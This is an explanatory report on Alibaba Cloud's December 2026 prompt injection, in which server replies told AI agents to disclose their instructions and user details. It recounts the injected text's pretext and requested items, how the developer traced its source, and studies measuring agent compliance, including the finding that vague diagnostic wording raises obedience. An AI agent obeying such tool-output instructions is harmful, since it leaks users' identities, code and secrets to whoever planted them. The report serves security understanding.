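# Alibaba Cloud's Prompt Injection of AI Agents, December 2026

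## How does text returned by a server come to instruct an AI agent?

In early December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, acknowledged that its servers had answered ordinary queries with text telling AI agents to hand over their own operating instructions and details of the user's computer. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Security researchers call the technique prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model acts on them although its user did not give them. It can work because of how agents are built, which is easiest to see in a single harmless request.

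### One request, from the user to the server and back

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by running commands and reading their results. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) similarly writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program, usually called the harness, sends text to the model, runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results to it.

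Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to list the company's cloud servers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness first assembles one long text, the prompt, from the agent's operating instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the machine such as the current folder, and finally the developer's request. The operating instructions, often called the system prompt, are the standing text that tells the agent its role, task, limits and permitted tools. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and produces new tokens that continue it. The result is either a final answer for the user or a request to run a tool.

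Here the model needs a tool, so it writes a command such as `aliyun ecs describe-instances`, which Alibaba Cloud's documentation gives for querying its rented servers. `aliyun` is the company's official command-line tool (CLI), a program operated by typed commands. The harness runs the command on the developer's computer, and the CLI turns it into a request to Alibaba Cloud's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a service and get answers.

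The request includes a User-Agent string, a short text meant to identify the program's name, version and operating system. Any program can send any string, so a server that sorts visitors by User-Agent can't be sure what they are.

The server presents a TLS certificate, a signed file that proves it controls its internet domain. A valid certificate makes it very unlikely that someone on the network is impersonating the server, unless the user's computer also trusts an extra certificate that would let an intermediary rewrite the traffic. The certificate shows only where an answer came from, and The Hacker News points out that instructions in an answer from a server with a valid certificate may still be unsafe to follow.

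The answer is normally a block of JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, with an entry for each server. The tool prints it, and the harness copies the printed text onto the end of the prompt, leaving the earlier contents unchanged. Text that a command or service returns to an agent, and that the model then reads, is called tool output. In Codex, as Bolin shows, the harness adds one item recording the command and another, labelled as the command's output, containing the printed text. The harness then sends the longer prompt to the model, which picks its next action. It may run the same command for another region, or write the developer a list and stop. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it hands control back.

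The basic loop doesn't check that a server query returns a list of servers. If the server returns a page of English prose instead, the loop puts that prose where the list would have gone, in the input the model uses to choose its next action.

The way the agent writes the command can affect how much of the answer it sees. An example in Alibaba Cloud's documentation passes the answer through a filter called `jq`, which extracts only the identifiers of running servers. An agent that used such a filter would probably not see most of an answer in a different format, though error messages often reach the model by a separate route.

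### Data and instructions in one stream

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older kinds of software. A website might build a database command by pasting a visitor's name into a line of SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could then make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

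Language models have no separate input for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the comparison with SQL injection is misleading. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, while a model uses all of its input to predict the next token. The developer's request and the server's answer are parts of the same sequence, and either can affect what the model generates next.

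Codex labels the parts of the sequence, giving each item in its initial prompt one of four roles (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) and tool output its own type. AI companies also train their models to prioritize real instructions over text in the data that only looks like an instruction. But the labels are themselves input to the same model, and they work only to the extent that training has taught the model to respect them. They make the model less likely to obey injected text, though they don't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely preventable, and that developers should plan for the remaining risk.

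That claim is about guarantees, and it would hold even if models ignored injected instructions nearly every time. Finding out how often current agents obey them requires measurement.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 for a trick that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had instructed GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text from English to French. The text was an order to ignore the directions above and output a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a long warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model and that it must not listen to them.

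Willison worried that companies were building products this way, by joining a fixed instruction and a customer's text into a single string. He named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped for a similar fix, with separate slots for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models. His post also describes how he got GPT-3 to print its own prompt by asking for a copy inside the text to be translated, an early example of something that matters in the Alibaba Cloud case.

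In these examples, the user is the attacker. This is direct prompt injection, and the party at risk is usually whoever built the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which an outsider with no access to the model plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve. A user who asks an innocent question then bears the consequences.

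The researchers tried this on real products and on their own test applications. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the user's open page from a sidebar, and instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them. The researchers also listed other routes, such as emails that an assistant reads for the user and code that a programming assistant imports. They warned that if the model has tools, the planted text can make it use them to send information back to the attacker.

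Alibaba Cloud's text counts as indirect prompt injection, since it reached the agent as tool output and the user had typed nothing like it. Greshake and colleagues, though, had in mind adversaries who get their text to a model through a web page or an email. Here the text came from the service the user meant to query, through that service's official tool. An agent has better grounds for trusting such an answer than a stranger's web page, which presumably makes an instruction inside it more persuasive. The definition of prompt injection doesn't settle whether to call this an "attack", which depends on the sender's purpose and on what the customer agreed to.

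### What a coding agent can read and do

The consequences of obeying depend on what the agent can access, which on a developer's own machine is a great deal. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a widely used coding agent, the agent can access files in the folder where the user starts it and in all its subfolders, plus files elsewhere if the user permits. It can see the project's state, including uncommitted changes and recent history, in Git, the system programmers use to record successive versions of their code. It can also run any command the user could.

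One short command prints the user's login name, and another prints the email address that Git attaches to the user's work. A third command is much broader. It lists the environment variables, which are settings shared by programs on the machine and often include passwords or access keys.

An agent's operating instructions are already in its context window, the text that the model can take in at one time, along with the user's requests and the output of earlier commands. A model that complied with a request for these instructions would only have to repeat them, without running a command to find them.

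Sending any of this off the machine takes a further step, normally a command that contacts an outside address, and the harness may intervene at that point. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs shell commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, so the user sees far fewer questions. Users can also approve particular commands in advance. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from other suppliers. A developer's protection therefore depends heavily on settings they may have chosen for convenience months earlier.

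David C compares the arrangement to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its broad authority on that party's behalf. He mentions a simple remedy from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to lower a model's privileges to a party's level while it processes information from that party. In the request above, the agent could still manage servers at Alibaba Cloud after reading the company's answer, but it could no longer open the developer's private files. This would be safe, but it would make coding agents much less useful, because people use them to combine outside information with local files.

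### Alibaba Cloud's documented support for agents

A customer who lets an agent operate the `aliyun` tool is using it as Alibaba Cloud suggests. The company presents the tool as a single way to manage more than 300 cloud services, and says AI agents can "generate commands and parse results directly", without a graphical interface. The tool has a built-in connector for outside AI applications such as Dify and LangChain. *Proxy an OpenAPI MCP server using aliyun mcp-proxy*, a separate Alibaba Cloud guide, explains how the connector manages login so that the application can call the company's services without handling credentials. The guide warns about the risks of giving such access too freely and advises customers to grant read-only permissions first.

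According to Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode*, versions 3.5.0 and later of the tool can detect common agent environments and automatically switch on a special mode. The tool then adds `AlibabaCloud-AIMode/enabled`, followed by a name that the user can change, to the User-Agent string of each request. The stated purpose is to distinguish agents' calls from manual ones for troubleshooting and statistics. The mode is openly documented, but users can turn it off, so it will not identify agents that they want to hide. The December incident involved version 3.3.4, which did not have this mode.

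AI Mode also structures the tool's error messages to give the cause of the failure and the next step to take, which should save an agent some failed attempts. This advice is a welcome instruction in tool output, and compilers and installers often print similar advice. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool output would be worse at its job, so the model has to judge each time whether the suggested step serves the user's task.

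Alibaba Cloud knew of the danger in general terms. Its *Qoder integration guide*, which describes a plugin for protecting a coding agent, lists prompt injection and the leaking of sensitive data among the risks. In March 2026 skills.sh's *Agent Trust Hub* (2026) published an automated audit of an Alibaba Cloud "skill", a package of instructions that teaches an agent to use the `aliyun` tool. The audit rated the skill "safe" overall, but it named responses from the Alibaba Cloud API as a possible entry point for indirect prompt injection. It found no markers to set those responses apart from instructions, and it noted that the agent reading them would have full access to the command line.

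## What did Alibaba Cloud send, and how was it found?

About nine months after that audit, Alibaba Cloud's API did return instructions to an agent, and the company itself had put them there. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on V2EX, a Chinese forum for programmers, noticed them. He was using version 3.3.4 of the `aliyun` tool on a Mac to look up ordinary facts about his account, such as its servers and bills. According to The Hacker News, this worked for about an hour. Then calls to several services began to fail, and some of them brought back the returned prompt, a long English text addressed to an AI agent, instead of an answer.

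### From the first errors to the company's reply

The Chinese technology site IT Home dates the discovery to Tuesday 1 December. The web portal NetEase carried its report as *阿里云被曝CLI钓鱼提示词注入* (2026), roughly "Alibaba Cloud exposed over phishing prompt injection in its CLI". The Hacker News wrote on Friday 4 December only that the failures began earlier that week, so the first errors may have occurred on Monday.

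Alibaba Cloud replied on Wednesday 2 December through its customer service account on the Chinese social network Weibo. It said its anti-abuse rules had blocked the requests and returned the prompt. IT Home had included the reply in its report by 22:07 that evening.

Alibaba Cloud's reply confirms that the text existed. Without it, the story would rest on one pseudonymous forum user, whose own tests pointed to the company's servers. The detailed list of what the text asked for still comes from the developer's post. Alibaba Cloud said only in general terms that the text requested information about the environment in which the task was running, and neither report mentions the company objecting to the list.

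Neither report explains how the developer spotted the text. His agent may have flagged it, or he may have read the output himself after the errors began.

The two reports also differ on which services were involved. The Hacker News reports that calls to the compute, database, billing and identity services failed, while one route to object storage, which holds customers' files, kept working. IT Home reports that the developer was querying object storage (OSS), rented servers (ECS), managed databases (RDS) and billing when Alibaba Cloud blocked some of the requests. It doesn't specify which requests were blocked or mention the identity service. The accounts can both be true, because IT Home lists the services he queried, not the ones that failed. Alibaba Cloud's object storage has its own interface, separate from the one most of its other services share, which might be why that route kept working.

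The two accounts of the developer's usage are harder to reconcile. The Hacker News describes the hour before the errors as normal use, while IT Home writes that the developer was querying "at high frequency". Earlier in the same article, IT Home reports that Alibaba Cloud gave this as its explanation, so the phrase may come from the company rather than the developer. Neither report gives a number of requests per minute.

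### A 7,153-byte answer

The returned prompt was 7,153 bytes long, enough for about a thousand words of plain English, or two printed pages. A typical error message from a cloud service is a line or two.

The prompt came as JSON, the same format as a normal answer. In Alibaba Cloud's own example, the answer to a query about servers contains a list called `Instances`, whose entries each have an identifier and a status such as "Running". The prompt had the same outer form but contained directions in English prose. A program that checked only for well-formed JSON would have accepted it, but one that looked for the list of servers would have failed, and a programmer would then have seen an error. An agent was the only kind of client that could read the prose and act on it.

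The text was written as if it came from an intermediary. The Hacker News quotes the line "The analysis proxy requires a client attestation payload". A proxy is a server that stands between a client and the service it is trying to reach, and a payload is the data that a message carries. Attestation means evidence of what a client is. In the strict sense it is cryptographic proof, such as a statement about the software on a computer, signed by a chip that the computer's owner can't easily tamper with. Alibaba Cloud asked for the client's own description of itself, which any client can make up. Neither report says whether the analysis proxy existed.

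The wording made the request look like a technical step in the connection. Agents routinely handle such steps, like renewing an expired login or supplying a missing parameter, and users expect them to do so without asking. A blunt order to reveal secrets would have looked much more suspicious there.

The text also included an address where the agent was to send the details. IT Home describes this address as a designated interface for submissions. The address does not appear in the text of either article, so it is unclear whether it was on a domain that a customer would have recognised as Alibaba Cloud's.

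### What each item reveals

Several of the requested items can identify a person. The computer's login name is the weakest identifier, because many machines use a generic name such as "admin". But on a personal Mac it is often a version of the owner's real name, and on a company laptop it may match a staff account. The Git commit email reveals more, because developers who publish code usually publish this address with it, and searching for it can turn up years of work under a real name. Some developers use a placeholder address to prevent this.

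The address of the project's code repository normally contains the names of the hosting service, the project, and the person or organisation that owns it. This information is already public for an open-source project, but a private project's name alone can reveal an unannounced product or a client. Some developers also store an access token in the address to avoid typing a password, and an agent that copied the full address would send the token too.

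The public IP address usually shows the user's internet provider or employer and a rough location. Alibaba Cloud already sees an IP address whenever a client connects. But many people run a VPN that carries only part of their traffic, so an agent that looked up its address through a foreign website might report a different one. Comparing the two addresses could show that a customer was using a VPN, and which one.

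Alibaba Cloud also asked for the cloud provider, region and instance (a single rented server), where these applied. These details wouldn't have applied to the developer's Mac, but many agents run on rented servers, sometimes with one of Alibaba Cloud's competitors. A rented server can look up facts about itself at a fixed internal address, which is 169.254.169.254 on several large clouds. The same lookup service can give programs on the server temporary access keys. The Hacker News lists only the provider, region and instance, while IT Home uses the word "metadata", which could cover more. Neither reports a request for keys, but an agent asked for "metadata" might have copied everything it found, including keys.

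The agent's name and model seem harmless by comparison, and the risk lay mostly in where the agent had to look for them. The text directed it to check environment variables and configuration files, and IT Home mentions Claude Code's model configuration in particular. An agent that listed all its environment variables to find the model name would have copied any access keys among them into its context window, even if it sent only the name. The configuration can also show that a customer reaches the model through a reseller. Alibaba develops its own Qwen models, so information about which rival models its cloud customers use would have some commercial value, although the company said it would use the details only for security.

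The remaining items describe the agent's work. The task is usually the user's request in their own words. It might be "list our servers", or it might name a customer, an unpatched security hole, or a launch date. The operating instructions may be partly public if the agent is a popular product, but many companies add their own rules about how their systems fit together and what employees may change. A company that sells its own agent may regard these instructions as a trade secret.

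An outsider who knows the agent's limits and permitted tools knows what it can do and where it will stop. A limit such as "ask before deleting anything" is meant to protect the user, but an attacker who knows about it can look for a harmful action that doesn't count as deleting. The list of tools may show that the agent can send email or change a production database, and tool names often reveal which internal systems a company runs.

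### What they reveal together

Together, the answers would link a named person to an employer, a project, a machine and their current task. Suppose the login name is "wanglei", the email address belongs to a payments company, the repository is called "refund-service" and the task is to find out why a database is slow. Even without a password, someone with these details could write that developer a convincing message about a slow refund database, with a malicious link in it.

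Alibaba Cloud could also have linked the answers to customer data it already had. Every request to its API includes credentials that identify a customer account, and the company knows what that account rents and what it pays. Most of the new information was of a kind the company would not normally have, such as which employee typed a command or which code the employee was working on.

Details about the agent also help people attack it. The internet security company Akamai argues in *從偵察到免費機票* ("From reconnaissance to a free plane ticket", 2026) that successful attackers first extract an agent's operating instructions, list its tools and learn the format of its data, and rarely use a generic command such as "ignore your rules". Its example is Varda, a fictional travel agent built from several cooperating AI agents. An attacker who knows which tool confirms a payment and what that tool's responses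 look like can forge one in the conversation, and Varda then confirms a flight that nobody has paid for.

Varda is an illustration, not a recorded crime, and nothing suggests that Alibaba Cloud planned anything similar. But the example shows why operating instructions, limits and tools are more sensitive together than separately. Alibaba Cloud asked for all of them in a single message, along with the model's name. Anyone who obtained the answers, through a later leak or a poorly protected channel, could have skipped much of the preparation that Akamai describes.

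### What the queries needed

The developer remarked that his queries needed none of this information, and Alibaba Cloud's documentation supports him. In its example of a query for servers, the command names the service, the operation and a region such as `cn-hangzhou`. The credentials come from a profile saved on the computer, and a customer with several profiles can add the name of the one to use. These details are enough for the service to check who is asking and look up the answer, so it doesn't need a Git email address.

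His own session is further evidence, since the tool had responded to him for about an hour without requesting any of it. The documentation for AI Mode also suggests that the service doesn't need the agent's identity. Alibaba Cloud states there that the mode changes neither the permissions of an API call nor the parameters of the request, so the service needs the same information to answer a person or an agent.

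A service may still want more information before it decides whether to answer. Websites show suspicious visitors a puzzle, and banks ask customers to confirm unusual payments. Alibaba Cloud gave a similar reason for the returned prompt. But a website's visitor sees the puzzle and can leave, and a bank asks the customer directly, whereas Alibaba Cloud put its questions to the customer's software, in a place where the customer might never have looked.

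### Whether anyone sent the data

ZengLeiPro supplied none of the information and never contacted the address in the text. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had returned the data. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. An agent that complied would have done so in the middle of a longer job, perhaps between two queries, and a user who had let it run commands without approval might have seen only the final result. The request would have left traces in the agent's session history, but few people read that history unless something has gone wrong. Alibaba Cloud could check its own records for any answers it received. It has also not said how many customers it sent the text to, or how long it had been sending it before 1 December.

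## How do we know who sent it, and does the company's explanation fit?

Until Alibaba Cloud replied on 2 December, nobody outside the company could be certain that it had written the returned prompt. An answer from a cloud service passes through several machines and programs before it reaches a developer's screen, and anyone who controlled one of them could replace it. The developer ran tests to narrow down the source, and one of the results is hard to reconcile with the company's later explanation.

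### Possible sources

One obvious possibility was that the text came from a tampered copy of the `aliyun` tool, which could print anything its maker chose without contacting Alibaba Cloud. OSV's *MAL-2026-916* (2026), an entry in a public database of security problems in open-source software, describes a similar attempt from earlier in the year. A series of malicious packages impersonated Alibaba Cloud on PyPI, the main index from which Python programmers install code. Their names closely resembled those of real Alibaba packages, and the newest contained heavily disguised code. Nothing connects these packages with the December text, but a developer who saw strange output from an Alibaba program had good reason to wonder whether the program was genuine.

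Other malware on the Mac could have changed the tool's output or its network traffic. Anyone able to read and rewrite the traffic between the Mac and the server could have done the same, such as a criminal on a public Wi-Fi network. Some employers also run servers that decrypt and inspect their staff's traffic for security, and the returned prompt contained the phrase "analysis proxy".

The remaining possible source was Alibaba Cloud's own servers. Even if the text came from there, the company might not have known about it, since an intruder could have added it.

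The information requested in the text counts against a tampered tool or other malware, though not decisively. A malicious program running on the Mac could have read the login name, the Git email address and many configuration files itself, so it had little need to ask an agent for them. A sender outside the Mac did need the agent's help. However, a program on the Mac might have had more trouble finding the agent's current task and operating instructions.

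### Tests without the official tool

The developer repeated his requests with a separate program written in Go, and with curl, a general-purpose program for contacting servers. IT Home reports that curl also received the abnormal text, as long as the request carried the official tool's complete User-Agent string. The curl requests didn't use the `aliyun` tool, so a tampered copy of it can't have produced the text.

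The curl result is stronger evidence here than the Go program's, because curl comes with macOS and contains no Alibaba code. Alibaba Cloud publishes Go libraries, and if the developer's program used one, it might share a fault with the official tool. Neither outlet mentions whether it did.

Switching programs doesn't rule out an interceptor, because the traffic still takes the same route. The developer therefore also used the Go program to check the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own API domain. An authority normally signs a server's certificate, and a more senior authority may sign that authority's certificate, in a chain that ends at a root certificate the computer already trusts. The server must also prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. Someone on a Wi-Fi network can redirect a connection to a different machine, but that machine can't complete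 the proof without Alibaba Cloud's private key.

The exception is a computer that trusts an extra root certificate, because whoever controls that root can issue a certificate for any domain and the computer will accept it. Employers' inspection servers and some tools that programmers install to debug their own traffic work this way. The developer checked his Mac for an extra root certificate and found none.

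This made it very unlikely that someone had intercepted the traffic on the network or that malware had redirected it. Malware with full control of the Mac could still have hidden a root certificate from the search, or changed the answers after the programs had decrypted them. But it would have had to do so for two unrelated programs, to request information that it could mostly have read directly.

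According to IT Home, the developer's tests pointed to the Alibaba machine where the encrypted connection ended, or to a gateway behind it. Large online services often decrypt traffic at the edge of their network, then pass each request through internal gateways that can check credentials and enforce limits before the request reaches a service such as the database. Any of these machines could have inserted the text, and the certificate would look the same from outside in each case. So the phrase "analysis proxy" may have been a fair description of a real gateway.

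### The User-Agent string

The developer then varied the User-Agent string. The returned prompt appeared only when the string exactly matched the one his copy of the tool sent. Changing just the version number or just the processor type in the string made the prompt disappear.

This result doesn't help much in identifying the sender, since an interceptor could also select requests by their User-Agent. The rule required an exact match down to the processor type, so it didn't target the `aliyun` tool in general. Alibaba Cloud's AI Mode adds a declaration that an agent is present, but the rule didn't rely on it, since the developer's version of the tool was too old to have AI Mode. A person typing commands into the same version on the same type of Mac would presumably have sent an identical string. If the company recognised an agent at work, it must have relied on something else, such as the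 speed or pattern of the calls.

The two reports differ on what the service returned after the string was changed. IT Home reports that normal responses resumed, which would mean that the developer's account was otherwise in good standing and that he could have escaped the block by altering one digit. The Hacker News reports that ordinary errors appeared. In that case, the service may have been refusing his requests anyway, with the string determining only whether he received a plain error or the prompt.

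Both descriptions could fit the same event. A test request sent through curl may have lacked valid credentials, which would normally produce an error. One reporter could then have called the result normal because the strange text was gone, while the other reported the error itself. This is a guess, and published accounts of the forum post don't settle it. Whether the request had valid credentials matters because a server that returned the prompt without them could not have been relying on a flag attached to the customer's account.

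### One machine, and a failed attempt to repeat the result

One person ran all of these tests on one Mac. The Hacker News notes that another forum user tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour.

The User-Agent result makes the second user's failed attempt much less surprising, even if nothing was wrong with the developer's computer. The string would not have matched if the second user had a different version of the tool or a different processor. The server may also have sent the prompt only to customers whose earlier activity looked suspicious, which would have excluded a forum user who sent a few test queries. The available reports don't include the second user's version, machine or number of requests, so the attempt is weak evidence either way.

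The tests therefore showed that Alibaba Cloud's systems were by far the most likely source, but they left three possibilities that no test on that Mac could have ruled out. The developer might have been mistaken or untruthful, the Mac might have had unusually capable malware, or an intruder might have been operating inside Alibaba's network.

The company's reply removed all three. It came from a verified account and attributed the prompt to the company's own policy. Because the admission was embarrassing, the company would have had good reason to report a forgery or a break-in if it had suspected one.

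The `aliyun` tool was therefore not at fault, although headlines about a problem in Alibaba's "CLI" could suggest it was. The tool printed what the server sent. Reinstalling the same version would not have helped, but installing a different version might have stopped the prompt by accident, because it would have changed the User-Agent string.

### What the company said

Alibaba Cloud said that a user, apparently acting through an AI agent, had called its command-line tool in a way that triggered a risk-control policy. Risk control is the company's term for automated rules that detect and block suspected abuse. The Hacker News gives the trigger as high-frequency calls, but the Chinese wording in IT Home's report means roughly "features such as high-frequency calling", so the company named one trigger without ruling out others.

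The prompt's stated purpose was to obtain information about the "abnormal" environment the task was running in. Alibaba Cloud said it wanted to analyse how suspicious automated callers behave so it could identify malicious attacks more accurately. It promised to use the information only for security.

The company described a way to study suspicious callers whose requests it had already blocked. The returned prompt gave a different reason, that the "analysis proxy" *required* the details, which suggests that the agent had to supply them to get its answer. Neither report mentions any assurance that an agent that complied would have got its list of servers. If it would not have, the reason given in the prompt was false.

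Alibaba Cloud then announced that it would use countermeasures only when it had a conclusive chain of evidence of malicious use, and that it would no longer deliver them as prompts. It also said that it had fully accepted users' feedback and was improving its policy.

IT Home's headline mixes up Alibaba Cloud's old practice with its new promise. In translation, it reports the company as saying that the measure is "only used in confirmed malicious-use scenarios" and that it will improve its risk-control policy. A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that the company had sent the prompt to proven attackers. But according to the article, the company will require conclusive evidence in future, and by its own account it acted on suspicion in the developer's case. Neither outlet reports any accusation that he had done something malicious, and the company's promise to wait for conclusive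 evidence would make little sense if it had already been doing so.

### Frequent calls and the single request

Some of the evidence fits the company's account well. The developer's queries worked for about an hour before the trouble started, as one would expect if a system was counting requests or gradually raising a suspicion score. One object-storage route kept working, which is also consistent with a rule at a gateway that handled only some services. Alibaba Cloud also encourages the use of agents, which make requests quickly. For example, a user might have an ordinary reason to ask for an inventory of servers, databases and disks across 20 regions. An agent that queried each combination separately would make 60 calls, possibly within a minute or two.

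The company hasn't published how many calls count as high-frequency in this case, so customers can't tell whether the developer did anything unusual or how to avoid the same treatment.

The Hacker News identifies the main problem with the company's explanation. The developer received the prompt in reply to a single request, as long as it contained the tool's exact string, so a high rate of requests was not needed to trigger it.

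The simplest way to reconcile the two is a flag that stayed in place after the activity that caused it had stopped. In that case, an hour of frequent calls would have put the developer on a list, and every later request that the server recognised as his would have triggered the prompt, even if he sent only one. The Hacker News also suggests that the earlier use may have left a trace tied to his setup.

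How the server would have recognised him depends on the disputed test result. If requests with altered strings got normal answers from the same account and internet address, a flag on the account or the address alone can't explain what happened. The flag would have had to cover a combination, such as this account together with this User-Agent string. Abuse-detection systems often combine several characteristics, since many innocent people can share one address. A combined flag would explain the hour's delay, the single request, the exact match and the second user's failure to see the prompt. If requests with altered strings got only errors, a simpler flag on the account would also fit.

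Another possibility is a fixed rule aimed at that particular string, perhaps because real abusers had been using the same version of the tool on the same type of machine. The company's phrase "features such as" would cover this. But a fixed rule with no other condition should have affected the developer from his first query, not after an hour, unless Alibaba Cloud introduced it during his session. Many other people with the same setup should also have complained, but only one recipient is publicly known.

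The company's explanation is therefore incomplete but may well be true. Frequent calls could have caused the flag even if there were none during the developer's later tests. Alibaba Cloud could resolve the apparent contradiction by explaining how long a flag lasts and what it attaches to.

### What the company left out

The statement leaves out the start date, the number of customers and whether any data arrived. Neither report mentions a limit on how long the company would keep such data, an offer to delete it, or a plan to notify the customers who received the prompt.

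"Security purposes" is also broad. The phrase could cover blocking a single attack or keeping a lasting profile of every customer who uses an agent. The company did not say which of its teams could see the information or whether it would link the answers to customer accounts.

### What the promise still allows

The promise about prompts is the stronger of the two changes because, taken literally, it rules out sending this kind of text even to a proven attacker. The rule about conclusive evidence then applies to any other countermeasures the company uses. Alibaba Cloud will decide for itself when the evidence is conclusive, and it has announced no outside check or way to appeal.

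Alibaba Cloud said, in The Hacker News's translation, that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". That covers only the form of the message, and the company did not promise to stop seeking the same details by other means. It could, for instance, build the collection into a future version of the `aliyun` tool, which runs on the customer's computer and could read the login name or the Git email address without involving an agent. Outsiders could discover this more easily because they can inspect the tool's code.

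It is also unclear what counts as a "prompt". AI Mode's error messages already suggest next steps to agents. An error message with instructions to run a diagnostic command and submit the results would look like ordinary technical help, but could have much the same effect as the returned prompt. Nothing indicates that Alibaba Cloud plans to do this. A commitment would be more useful if it listed the information that the company will not request through a customer's agent in any format.

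The timing is also uncertain. The Hacker News describes the changes as applying from now on. IT Home reports that the company was still adjusting its policy on 2 December and that the new conditions would apply once it finished, with no completion date. On 4 December The Hacker News still considered it unclear whether the change was complete, and we know of no later company statement or independent test that confirms it.

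Customers can't easily check whether the company has changed the rule, because the company controls it on its own servers and a change need not appear in a new version of the tool or in its release notes. A normal answer to an ordinary query proves little, because most customers apparently never saw the prompt. The most informative test would be for the developer to repeat the same request with the same account, address and User-Agent string. Even then, a normal answer might mean only that his flag had expired.

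## Would an AI agent have handed over the data?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the returned prompt on AI agents. In the one known case, no data left the developer's Mac, but it is unclear whether his agent refused or he stepped in. Any answer therefore relies on experiments with similar requests, which suggest that many agents running without human approval would have sent at least part of the data but would have been less likely to send all of it. The results vary widely between products, and most come from models that were no longer the latest by December 2026.

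A direct test would not be hard to build. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of data theft from coding agents, ran each agent in an isolated container with a planted secret and a fake web server. It counted an attack as successful if the server received a request containing the secret, and separately recorded whether the agent raised an alarm. An agent that silently ignored the returned prompt would have protected the data without letting the customer know that anyone had asked for it.

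### Instructions in a server's error messages

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the Alibaba Cloud case. The researchers built a small to-do-list application, controlled its server, and gave a coding agent an ordinary job, such as repairing a failed test that depended on the server. When the agent triggered the failure, the server returned an error message that gave a plausible cause, such as missing configuration, and presented an unrelated action as part of the repair. The ten actions they tried included reporting the machine's IP address, collecting details of its local accounts and sending a secret key, always a fake one, to a given address.

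In a bare research harness, five models carried out the action in 2,845 of 3,000 runs, or 94.8%. Describing the action or printing the command didn't count as carrying it out. Two commercial agents complied less often. Codex, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, complied in 61.3% of runs, and Claude Code, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 58.7%. The table shows how often each agent supplied particular kinds of information, based on 15 runs per figure. An SSH key is a file that lets its holder log in to other computers.

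| Requested information | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | 100% | 100% |
| Network settings | 80% | 93% |
| SSH key, sent to a given address | 93% | 60% |
| API key, sent to a given address | 87% | 53% |
| Local account details | 13% | 0% |
| Local account details, after rewording | 73% | 40% |

Both agents were more likely to send out a private key than to collect account details, even though account details are much less sensitive. Fu and colleagues found that the agents most resisted messages containing explicit commands, file paths or changes to permissions. When they rewrote three of these messages in vaguer, diagnostic language that asked for the same action, the agents complied with all three much more often. Part of the agents' resistance was therefore a reaction to suspicious words. Alibaba Cloud's phrase "client attestation payload" is similarly vague, but its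 text also pointed the agent to environment variables and configuration files, which may have looked more suspicious.

The 100% for IP addresses is less alarming than it looks, because a run counted as a success if the address appeared anywhere in the agent's visible output, which could include its reply to the user. The rows for keys are a better guide to whether an agent would send data away, because those runs counted only if the fake key reached the researchers' server. But that server was on the local machine, and an agent might be more suspicious of an unknown address on the internet. Also, nobody approved or rejected the agent's commands during the runs.

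Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent's compliance depends on where it finds an instruction. They put the same text in a debugging document, in a log file, or in the server's reply to the agent's request, and told the agent to look there. GPT-5.4-mini complied in 8.9% of runs with the document, 35.6% with the log and 93.3% with the reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. Alibaba Cloud's text arrived as a reply to the agent's own request, the placement that both models complied with most often.

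### Lower rates in other tests

Agents were more resistant in one similar situation that Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They hid twelve traps in software projects and asked agents, in nine combinations of harness and model, to install everything the projects needed. In one trap, a Python error message recommended a package that an attacker controlled. Every combination refused to install it, whereas Codex and Claude Code had installed an untrusted package in at least 93% of runs in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

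Bagmar and Saraf used some newer models, which may explain part of the difference. The kind of clue probably matters too. Their agents were good at noticing a wrong package name, which a model can compare with names it learned in training, but they missed wrong sources and installed packages from unknown servers almost every time.

The harness also made a large difference. In one trap, the project's instructions were to fetch packages from an untrusted server on the local machine. The same model caught this in 10 of 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another, with nothing else changed. When the untrusted server was on the internet, the second harness did better. So two customers using the same model with different harnesses could have had different results with the returned prompt.

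The largest recent test had the lowest attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for a fixed spot in an email, file, web page or tool response, and tried to make the model do something harmful to its user. They succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 2.5% across the coding scenarios.
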